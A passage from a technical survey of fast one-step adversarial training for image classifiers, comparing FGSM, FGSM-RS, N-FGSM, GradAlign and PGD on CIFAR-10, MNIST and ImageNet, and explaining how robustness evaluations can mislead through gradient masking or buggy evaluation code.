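To find out why the results differed, Wong and colleagues trained networks with both methods on MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3. The methods differ in the random start and the gradient step, so they also paired each method's start with the other's step. They trained ten networks for each of the four combinations.

The last column of the table gives accuracy under PGD, presumably with the same 50 steps and ten restarts as in the other tests. The two columns before it give the results of the earlier linear-loss calculations for each combination.

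| Random start | Gradient step | Mean squared perturbation per feature | Mean gain, as a share of FGSM's | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 or −0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | $0.50\varepsilon^2$ | 50% | 34.6 ± 36.1% |
| +0.15 or −0.15 | 0.30 | $0.63\varepsilon^2$ | 75% | 26.5 ± 32.5% |
| Uniform, −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | $0.44\varepsilon^2$ | 44% | 72.9 ± 10.4% |
| Uniform, −0.3 to 0.3 (FGSM-RS) | 0.30 | $0.67\varepsilon^2$ | 75% | 86.2 ± 0.8% |

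A standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 35% implies that some R+FGSM runs produced fairly robust networks and others almost completely failed. The uniform start raised the mean and made the runs much more consistent.

The second and fourth rows are the most informative pair because their attacks are equally strong on a linear loss and change the digits by almost the same amount. The attacks differ mainly in whether the start takes two values or a continuous range, yet accuracy under PGD was 26.5% in one case and 86.2% in the other. Clipping makes the calculated columns less reliable for MNIST, but it seems unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

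### Robust training in minutes

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255 and tested it against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, which later papers call PGD-50-10. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 min |
| FGSM, early stopping | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 min |
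| FGSM started from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM-RS, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 min |
| FGSM-RS, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM-RS, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 min |
| FGSM-RS, step of 16/255, early stopping | 70.9% | 40.4% | 8.8 min |
| "Free" training | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 min |

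Even starting from a perturbation left over from other images prevented the collapse, which supports the guess that the benefit comes from starting somewhere other than zero. When the step was 16/255, twice the budget, the random start hardly changed the final perturbation, and training collapsed as it did with plain FGSM.

Whether FGSM-RS matches PGD training depends on the PGD result used for comparison. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack without restarts, for a different architecture. When Wong and colleagues trained a network with PGD in their own setup, it was 4.6 percentage points more robust than the best FGSM-RS network.

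Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under PGD-50-10 in about 6 minutes, while the original PGD training took more than 80 hours on their hardware. Most of this speed-up came from general techniques for fast training, namely half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls during training and cuts the number of epochs needed. With the same techniques, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training only about 2.8 times as fast. Each FGSM-RS epoch was about four times as fast as a PGD epoch, as expected from two backward passes per batch instead of eight, but FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs and PGD only ten.

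Wong and colleagues did not use early stopping for their best FGSM-RS result. When they did use it, they ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This preserved some robustness in runs that would otherwise have collapsed, but clean accuracy was only about 71% because training ended before the network had learned the task well. The short schedule may have helped FGSM-RS in a similar way, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a cyclic learning rate can act as implicit early stopping.

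One-step training can mask gradients, so accuracy under PGD might still overstate robustness. Wong and colleagues checked this on small MNIST networks with a mixed-integer linear program, an exact method that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. At a budget of 0.1, they verified 96.8% of the digits as robust for the FGSM-RS network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 97.5% and 97.7%, so that attack missed adversarial examples for only about 1% of the digits. This is strong evidence that the robustness was real at 0.1, but the networks were trained at 0.3, where the program was too large to solve.

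On ImageNet, the researchers compared FGSM-RS with "free" training. Under PGD-50-10 at a budget of 2/255, FGSM-RS reached 43.4% accuracy and free training reached 43.3%. At 4/255, the figures were 30.2% and 31.1%. FGSM-RS training took 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points lower.

### Where FGSM-RS fails again

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the CIFAR-10 training at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. FGSM-RS raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 its accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 0%. At 16/255 with early stopping, FGSM-RS reached 22.2% and ten-step PGD training reached 30.7%.

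De Jorge and colleagues found the same limit. On CIFAR-10, their FGSM-RS networks had 46.1% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and 0% at every larger budget they tried, from 10/255 to 16/255. They write that the method already fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results contradict this. On SVHN, FGSM-RS failed at 6/255.

The limit also depends on the network and the training schedule. De Jorge and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional architecture, with plain FGSM, and its accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 44.0% when trained at 8/255 but 0.1% at 10/255. They also cite two papers in which longer training made FGSM-RS more likely to collapse.

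On ImageNet, the two groups got opposite results at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% accuracy under PGD-50-10 with plain FGSM training and 0.1% with FGSM-RS. De Jorge and colleagues measured 0.1% with plain FGSM and 16.5% with FGSM-RS. Both groups based their training on Wong and colleagues' ImageNet recipe, though de Jorge and colleagues left out its changes in image size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with different random seeds because it would have taken too much computation. Near the perturbation size at which training starts to fail, small differences between runs may determine whether it collapses, so neither result shows that a random start generally helps or hurts on ImageNet.

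### Why does the random start help?

Wong and colleagues attribute the benefit to more varied perturbations. FGSM and R+FGSM change each feature only by $\varepsilon$ or not at all, so a network trained on them could remain vulnerable to the values in between. When the researchers ran PGD on a collapsed network, the perturbations did lie between the original values and the edge of the neighbourhood more often than on a robust network.

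Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the variety from ten-step PGD training. After computing each perturbation, they moved it to a corner of the neighbourhood, where every feature has changed by exactly $\varepsilon$. If a network has to train on intermediate values, this version should have failed as FGSM does. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, it reached 50.6 ± 0.2% accuracy under the PGD-50-10 attack, compared with 50.5 ± 0.2% for normal PGD training and 0% for FGSM. They conclude that variety is not crucial, and that training succeeds if the attack finds a corner where the loss is high enough.

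The experiment shows that training against a strong attack can make a network robust using corners alone. Variety could still help a weak attack, because PGD already avoids the errors that make FGSM fail. The MNIST comparison above suggests that it does help a one-step attack.

They proposed that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation. To test this, they removed the randomness and shortened the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, roughly the average size of an FGSM-RS perturbation. All three methods used early stopping.

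| Training attack, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 8/255 | 36.4 ± 1.7% |
| FGSM, step of 7/255 | 45.4 ± 0.5% |
| FGSM-RS, step of 10/255 | 45.6 ± 0.2% |

At this budget, a shorter step worked as well as a random start, but the random start seems to do more than shorten the perturbation. By the earlier formula, FGSM-RS at a budget of 9/255 changes each feature by a root mean square of 8/255. In the same paper, plain FGSM training collapsed with perturbations of that size, while FGSM-RS still worked. The difference is small, and the exact limits may vary between runs.

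N-FGSM is a larger problem for this explanation because its perturbations are longer. De Jorge and colleagues also tested whether N-FGSM works simply because of that extra length. When they lengthened the gradient step without adding noise, accuracy under PGD-50-10 was still 0%, so the noise must help in some way other than by lengthening the perturbation.

They suggest that the noise smooths the loss. Training on noisy copies of an image lowers the average loss around it, which for small noise is approximately

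$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big] \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\rho^2}{6} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}, \qquad \eta_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\rho, \rho).$$

The second term penalises a loss that curves upwards around the image. Its weight grows with the square of the noise size $\rho$, so doubling $\rho$ from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ makes the penalty four times as strong. The formula is only a guide, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere and N-FGSM adds a gradient step to the noise.

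To support the smoothing explanation, de Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image after training. The loss was close to linear for N-FGSM and badly distorted for FGSM and FGSM-RS, which had both collapsed. The plots fit the explanation, but they would probably look similar if the noise had prevented the collapse in some other way.

De Jorge and colleagues multiplied each feature's FGSM-RS perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1, which prevented collapse at every budget they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The scaling makes the perturbation both shorter and more varied, so the result doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

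### Penalising misaligned gradients

Instead of relying on a random start in the attack, Andriushchenko and Flammarion use one to measure whether the loss is still locally linear. Their method, GradAlign, adds the penalty on misaligned gradients mentioned earlier to the loss on FGSM examples:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) + \lambda \Big[ 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big) \Big].$$

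Here $\delta$ is the FGSM perturbation, $\eta$ is a uniform random start inside the neighbourhood, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is 1 minus the gradient alignment. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the fall in alignment during the collapse described earlier would add 0.18 to the training loss.

The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, not their lengths, so it keeps FGSM accurate without directly making the network robust. For example, the 100-weight linear model has perfectly aligned gradients, but FGSM still changes its predictions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found that using the penalty without FGSM examples did not significantly improve robustness.

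Updating the weights requires calculating how each weight affects the direction of an input gradient. This means backpropagating through a backward pass, which made training take about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 45.1% for FGSM-RS and 50.0% for ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, it reached 28.9%, compared with 0% for FGSM-RS and 33.2% for PGD training. GradAlign's accuracy was lower under AutoAttack, at 44.5% for 8/255 and 20.6% for 16/255.

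Preventing collapse doesn't make a network useful at very large budgets. At 32/255, the GradAlign network had 12.9% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and only 23.1% on clean images. A network that gave every image the same label would score 10% on both.

The right strength for the penalty depends on the budget and the training schedule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used $\lambda = 0.2$ at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. They chose these values using test-set results, which slightly favours their method. With a longer training schedule at 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.2$ no longer prevented collapse and raised it to 0.632. For a wide network on SVHN, they found no setting that worked well at budgets of 6/255 or more. *SORA* fixes $\lambda$ at 0.2 for its GradAlign baseline on every dataset and architecture, which may understate GradAlign's performance where a stronger penalty is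 needed.

### More noise and no projection

N-FGSM drops the projection, so de Jorge and colleagues could add more noise without weakening the gradient step. In their CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255, N-FGSM with noise up to $\varepsilon$ and a gradient step of $1.25\varepsilon$ differs from FGSM-RS only in lacking the projection. Removing the projection raised accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 46.1% to 49.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 77.3%. Part of the gain therefore probably came from training on larger perturbations, which often raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy.

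A longer gradient step requires more noise to prevent collapse. With noise up to $0.5\varepsilon$, training worked with a step of $\varepsilon$ but collapsed with a step of $1.25\varepsilon$. With noise up to $\varepsilon$, it worked with a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ but collapsed at $1.5\varepsilon$. The default settings, noise up to $2\varepsilon$ and a step of $\varepsilon$, therefore leave a safety margin at this budget. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave almost the same results, so the shape of the distribution doesn't seem to matter when it is continuous.

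They then compared the methods at several budgets, using the same budget for training and testing. The table gives their accuracies under PGD-50-10 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Training compute is relative to FGSM training and, for the two PGD rows, is calculated from the number of backward passes.

| Training attack | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
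| FGSM | 1 | 67.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM-RS | 1 | 66.1% | 46.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 3 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 1.5 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 5.5 | 68.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matched or slightly exceeded GradAlign with a third of the computation. At 4/255, all the methods were within about two percentage points of each other and FGSM-RS was the worst, so a random start isn't worth using where plain FGSM training already works. Two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs at 16/255, so a second gradient only postpones collapse.

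N-FGSM avoids collapse with a single gradient step, but it still does worse than ten-step PGD training. The gap grew from 1.2 percentage points at 4/255 to 4.6 at 16/255.

PGD-50-10 overestimates robustness more at large perturbation budgets. N-FGSM and GradAlign remained close under AutoAttack, with accuracies of 44.4% and 44.1% at 8/255 and 19.0% and 18.4% at 16/255.

N-FGSM can also stabilise other one-step methods. GAT and NuAT, two regularisation methods, normally use a version of FGSM-RS with coin-toss noise. At 16/255, their accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 1.3% and 3.3%. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced the training attack with N-FGSM, accuracy rose to 27.9% and 29.2%. At 8/255, GAT with N-FGSM reached 51.8%, slightly above ten-step PGD training.

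N-FGSM needs its noise or step size adjusted in some settings. On ImageNet at 6/255, it beat FGSM-RS by only 0.6 percentage points under PGD-50-10, using a learning-rate schedule that the researchers found by accident and that didn't help the other methods. In longer CIFAR-10 training at 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse, but its accuracy under PGD-50-10 fell from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% at the end. This was ordinary robust overfitting, which noise evidently doesn't prevent.

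### The methods compared in 2026

Papers on fast adversarial training often use different networks and schedules, which makes their results hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods with shared settings and trained each network for 100 epochs. They averaged the weights over training and smoothed the target labels, both of which tend to improve robustness.

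The table shows some of the paper's results, with standard deviations over three runs. PGD-50 is PGD with 50 steps, and the paper doesn't mention restarts. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. LIET, a method from 2025, removes label information during training to prevent collapse. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget, but the CIFAR-10 results are typical of 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD-50 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
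|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% | 14.9 ± 3.8% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | 48.3% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 21.4 ± 2.2% | 16.3 ± 0.7% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 0.5% | 18.8 ± 0.1% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 17.9 ± 0.2% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 54.6% | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 14.4 ± 3.3% | 10.2 ± 0.4% | 49 min |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 26.6 ± 0.1% | 19.9 ± 0.1% | 43 min |
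| PGD | 46.3% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 21.4 ± 0.2% | 17.0 ± 0.1% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.2% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% | 19.8 ± 0.2% | 117 min |

N-FGSM and GradAlign again gave similar robustness on CIFAR-10, and N-FGSM took about a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM took 2.3 hours, PGD training 7.9 and GradAlign 10.0. GradAlign also produced less robust models than N-FGSM there, so on these results there is little reason to choose it for larger images.

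Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The claim that they can surpass it depends on comparing them with PGD without weight averaging. Pan and Yao say that every method used weight averaging, but they list PGD with and without it separately, so the plain PGD network was apparently trained without it. No one-step method had higher AutoAttack accuracy than PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was 0.1 percentage points ahead, which is within the variation between runs. Pan and Yao are also among LIET's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, LIET came within half a percentage point of the best PGD result on all three datasets, in well under half the training time.

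In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a method that collapsed in its last epochs could look stable, because for each run they kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. This has much the same effect as early stopping, and it probably explains why plain FGSM training scored 37% under AutoAttack instead of 0%.

Large differences between runs are a better sign of trouble. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS's accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across runs, about 13 times that of N-FGSM. NuAT was among the best methods on CIFAR-10, but it became unstable on CIFAR-100 and did worse than plain FGSM training on Tiny-ImageNet.

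ELLE, which penalises departures from local linearity, gave the most erratic results. On CIFAR-10, its networks had 47.2 ± 8.8% accuracy under PGD-50 but 32.5 ± 25.3% under AutoAttack. If two of the three runs gave similar results, the third network must have had about 37% accuracy under PGD-50 and only about 3% under AutoAttack. Selecting networks by their accuracy under PGD would not have ruled out such a failure, because PGD missed most of the damaging perturbations.

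## What do one-step attacks reveal and miss about a network's neighbourhood?

If an attack changes the predicted label without exceeding the budget, the neighbourhood contains an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the altered input. A failed attack shows only that the network classifies one more point correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, but establishing that the defence works requires showing that no attack can succeed.

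### What a success and a failure prove

The same reasoning applies to the loss. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the points that several attacks reach within the budget. The highest loss among them is a lower bound on the worst loss in the neighbourhood:

$$\max_j L(\theta, x_j, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

If FGSM reaches a loss of 0.5, R+FGSM 0.9 and PGD 1.7, the worst loss in the neighbourhood is at least 1.7. Another attack can raise this bound but never lower it. The bound holds even if misleading gradients make it too low to be useful, because it depends only on the loss at points the attacks reached.

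A failed attack is more informative if there is a known limit on how far the network departs from linearity. Let $h(x)$ be the gap between the correct class's logit and a rival's, let $g$ be the gradient of this gap, and suppose that the linear approximation is never off by more than $E$ in the neighbourhood. Then

$$h(x + \delta) \ge h(x) - \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - E.$$

Suppose the gap is 5 at the original image, the linear approximation predicts a fall of at most 3, and $E$ is 1. The gap then stays at 1 or more, so this rival can't win anywhere in the neighbourhood. For a linear model $E$ is zero, which is why a failure of FGSM was conclusive for logistic regression. For a deep network, someone would have to prove that a value of $E$ holds at every point in the neighbourhood. Measuring the error at FGSM's end point, or at a thousand random points, doesn't prove this.

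A successful attack is less conclusive when the network behaves randomly, because the same image can get different labels on different runs. The defence in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), for example, chooses among several versions of each block of layers every time the network runs. For such defences, Carlini and colleagues advise checking that the attack works with the randomness fixed, then looking for perturbations that fool the network across many random draws.

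### Counting gradients

Gradient computations are a convenient unit of cost, because they take most of an attack's time and don't depend on the hardware.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 10,000 |
| R+FGSM or FGSM-RS, one start | 1 | 10,000 |
| R+FGSM or FGSM-RS, $r$ restarts | $r$ | 100,000 for 10 restarts |
| PGD, $k$ steps | $k$ | 500,000 for 50 steps |
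| PGD, $k$ steps, $r$ restarts | $kr$ | 5,000,000 for 50 steps and 10 restarts |

Computing each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, and checking the final label takes one more forward pass. AttackBench, a benchmark described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), allows every attack the same total number of forward and backward passes. It scores each attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found.

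The first gradient often lowers accuracy more than any later one. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with one gradient, about a third of the 9.5 points that the strongest PGD attack achieved with 2,000. This ratio doesn't hold for networks trained on one-step attacks, where FGSM may barely lower accuracy while PGD reduces it to zero.

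One-step attacks take little compute, which helps the evaluator, but it isn't realistic to assume that an attacker has so little. Carlini and colleagues note that there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 iterations but not 1,000.

With 100 gradients per image, an evaluator could run R+FGSM from 100 random starts, PGD for 100 steps from one start, or PGD for ten steps from each of ten starts. Repeating FGSM would be pointless because it returns the same image every time. That repeatability is useful for comparing two versions of a network, since any change in the result must come from the network. Random starts add variety, but they add noise to the comparison unless the evaluator uses the same starts for both versions.

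### One strong direction or many weaker ones

FGSM tests only the direction that looks most damaging, so a success doesn't show how many other directions would also cause an error. Tramèr and colleagues investigated this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by searching for many perturbations, at right angles to one another, that each cause an error.

Demanding more directions makes each of them weaker. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

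$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (g \cdot u_i)^2 \le \|g\|_2^2.$$

If $k$ perpendicular directions all raise a linear loss equally, none can have a slope above $\|g\|_2/\sqrt{k}$. Tramèr and colleagues proved a similar result for the L∞ budget by constructing $k$ perpendicular perturbations that each change every feature by $\varepsilon$ and have an expected gain of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1/\sqrt{k}$. FGSM's gain is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so each perturbation is expected to achieve half of that when $k=4$ and a tenth when $k=100$.

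For four features that matter equally, reversing FGSM's change to one feature at a time gives four directions. Any two of them agree on two features and disagree on two, so they are perpendicular. Each changes three features the same way as FGSM and one the opposite way, which leaves half of FGSM's gain. With 100 directions, each agrees with FGSM on only 55% of the features.

The search found no adversarial directions for about 80% of the 500 images on the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, but it found more than 90 directions for most of the rest. On the ordinary Inception v3, it found more than 50 directions for 30% of the images. On a third network, trained partly on perturbations from other models, only a small fraction of images had many adversarial directions.

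An average would hide this split. If 80 images out of 100 had no adversarial directions and 20 had 95 each, the mean would be 19, the same as for a network with exactly 19 directions around every image. Yet an attacker could fool the first network on only 20 images and the second on all 100. A success rate would distinguish these two networks, but it would not distinguish the first from a network with one direction around each of 20 images and none around the rest. The researchers therefore plotted the share of images with at least $k$ directions, for each $k$ up to 100.

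The 80% also needs careful reading, because the search considered only directions aligned with the gradient, and this network's gradients were misleading. At a budget of 16 levels, R+FGSM fooled the same network on about 55% of the images it had classified correctly. Even if these included every image with a known adversarial direction, roughly a third of all the images had an adversarial example nearby that the search missed. (This is approximate, since the two tests used different images and different versions of the attack.)

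### Typical points and worst points

A network can classify almost every point in a neighbourhood correctly and still have adversarial examples there. Wang and colleagues found that a randomly chosen direction very rarely leads to one.

Random sampling can bound the share of the neighbourhood that the network misclassifies. If 100,000 uniform random points all get the right label, that share is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This bound describes robustness to typical noise, but it is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. For a CIFAR-10 image, the points at which all 3,072 features have moved in FGSM's direction make up $2^{-3072}$ of the neighbourhood, or about one part in $10^{925}$. No practical amount of sampling would reach them, but FGSM reaches one with a single gradient.

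The success rate of R+FGSM, averaged over many random starts, falls between an average-case and a worst-case measure of the neighbourhood, because each run follows its random start with a gradient step meant to increase the loss. This average shouldn't be used in place of robust accuracy, which depends only on the most damaging point near each input.

| Question | Suitable probe | Gradients per image | What the probe leaves open |
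|---|---|---|---|
| How does the network handle typical noise? | Random points in the neighbourhood | 0 | Whether rare adversarial examples exist |
| Does the obvious direction lead to an error? | FGSM at several budgets | 1 | All other directions |
| How many separate directions lead to errors? | Perpendicular perturbations aligned with the gradient | 1 | Directions that the gradient doesn't indicate |
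| Is the gradient at the image misleading? | FGSM compared with a randomised variant | 2 or more | Whether gradients at random points mislead too |
| How much does the result depend on the start? | Repeated R+FGSM or FGSM-RS | One per start | How bad the worst point is |
| How much accuracy survives a strong attack? | PGD with restarts, AutoAttack, attacks designed for the defence | Hundreds or more | Whether a better attack exists |
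| Is the neighbourhood free of adversarial examples? | A certified bound or exact verification | Varies | Other images, larger budgets |

Running FGSM at several budgets takes only one gradient computation because the gradient's signs stay the same. The evaluator moves further along the same line and runs the network forward at each point.

### Signs that a result misleads

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence has made its gradients useless to an attacker. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They designed attacks to get round it, which broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

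The table lists their five signs and a network from *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) that passed every check. Entries without a stated budget use the network's standard one.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Accuracy of the network that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can correct its course, so it has probably got stuck or has bad settings | 76.3% under 1 PGD step, 43.7% under 20 |
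| A transfer or gradient-free attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more | 59.2% under transferred PGD, 43.7% under white-box PGD |
| An attack without a limit fails on some images | The attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else | 0% at 255/255 |
| Random sampling finds errors that the attack missed | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing | No errors in 100 random points around each image that PGD failed on |
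| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one | 43.7%, 10.7%, 0.5% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

Two of these checks were weaker than they could have been. One used 100 random points, but Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000. The other compared 20 PGD steps with a single step, which is usually much shorter than the full budget, so the 20 steps would beat it even if they had stopped well short of the worst point. FGSM would have been a harder comparison because it uses the whole budget.

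One-step attacks can also produce these warning signs on a network with usable gradients. FGSM always moves by the full budget, so it can overshoot a narrow region of errors, and its success rate may then fall as the budget grows. Kurakin and colleagues saw a small fall on an ordinary Inception v3 between budgets of 8 and 16 levels. An evaluator can rule out overshooting by also trying shorter steps along the same line and counting a success at any of them.

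The checks can expose a faulty evaluation from its published numbers alone. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined Sabre, a defence that processes each input before classifying it. On recordings of spoken commands, Sabre's reported accuracy rose with the strength of the attack, from 83.6% without an attack to 91.2% under FGSM, 95.4% under seven-step PGD and 95.7% under 20-step PGD.

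The cause was one line in the evaluation code that replaced the true gradient of the processing step with a crude approximation, a technique meant for steps that have no usable gradient. Removing the line reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 0%. Sabre's developers then changed the defence three times, and Carlini broke each version. One version rounded inputs to a few levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD made no progress and the network appeared to keep 90% accuracy. Ignoring the rounding while computing the attack reduced accuracy to 0%. In the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the direction of its steps lowered it to 4%.

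Ordinary implementation choices can weaken an attack too. Software libraries usually average the loss over a batch of images, which divides every image's gradient by the batch size. This wouldn't affect FGSM in exact arithmetic, because it uses only the gradient's signs, but very small entries can round to zero. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, found that larger batches weakened both one-step attacks and PGD on all four ImageNet networks they tested. The success rate fell most for an L2 version of PGD on Inception v3, from 94.5% for single images to 85.5% for batches of 128. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect.

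A robustness estimate can pass all five checks and still be wrong. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that showed none of the warning signs, even though earlier tests had overestimated their robustness. According to the paper, the cause is a loss in which one term dominates the gradient and pulls the attack in a poor direction. An iterative attack still makes progress on such a loss and beats FGSM, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the problem.

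### How evaluators test networks now

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks. None of AutoAttack's four attacks is one-step. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two self-adjusting versions of PGD (both called Auto-PGD), Fast Adaptive Boundary, and the gradient-free Square Attack.

Variety can matter more than extra steps. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, going from ten PGD steps to 50 lowered the accuracy of N-FGSM networks on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 percentage points, while switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another 5.3. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Networks trained with SSAT, another one-step method, were 5 percentage points more accurate than PGD-trained ones under 50-step PGD and 6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. (These PGD-trained networks were the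 ones without weight averaging.)

AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, so some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, which gave accuracies about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. Papers disagree about whether Auto-PGD is worth using instead of plain PGD. The paper that introduced AutoAttack, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), compared Auto-PGD with momentum PGD at seven step sizes and found that Auto-PGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse.

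A fixed set of attacks can't be designed in advance for every defence. Sabre's developers treated AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, but Carlini notes that AutoAttack's creators present it as complementary to adaptive attacks.

Testing at one budget also doesn't show how accuracy changes with the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation for each image, so the results give an accuracy for every budget. If the smallest perturbations found for three images are 3, 7 and 12 levels, accuracy is at most two-thirds at a budget of 5 and one-third at a budget of 8. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies how comparisons between models change as the budget grows.

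Certified bounds are the only results here that can rule out adversarial examples. *Stop Walking in Circles!* notes that they usually require computationally heavy optimisation or repeated random sampling for every prediction. Carlini and colleagues point out that they also cover only the images someone has checked, not new ones. Attacks remain useful for testing the software that computes the bounds. If FGSM finds an adversarial example in a neighbourhood that a program has certified as safe, the program has a bug.

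One-step attacks are therefore still useful as quick first tests and as baselines that a working iterative attack should beat, but their main use is in training. Most of the methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark train on one-step attacks, but the benchmark tests the resulting networks with PGD, AutoAttack and a newer attack based on relaxed constraints.

### Vision-language models and text

Vision-language models take images as input, so FGSM applies to them directly, but recent evaluations mainly use iterative attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) tested three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At a budget of 1/255, 100-step PGD reduced their average accuracy over six datasets to between 2.9% and 5.9%. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks on LLaVA, which answers questions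 about images, almost always succeeded when the model used the original CLIP image encoder.

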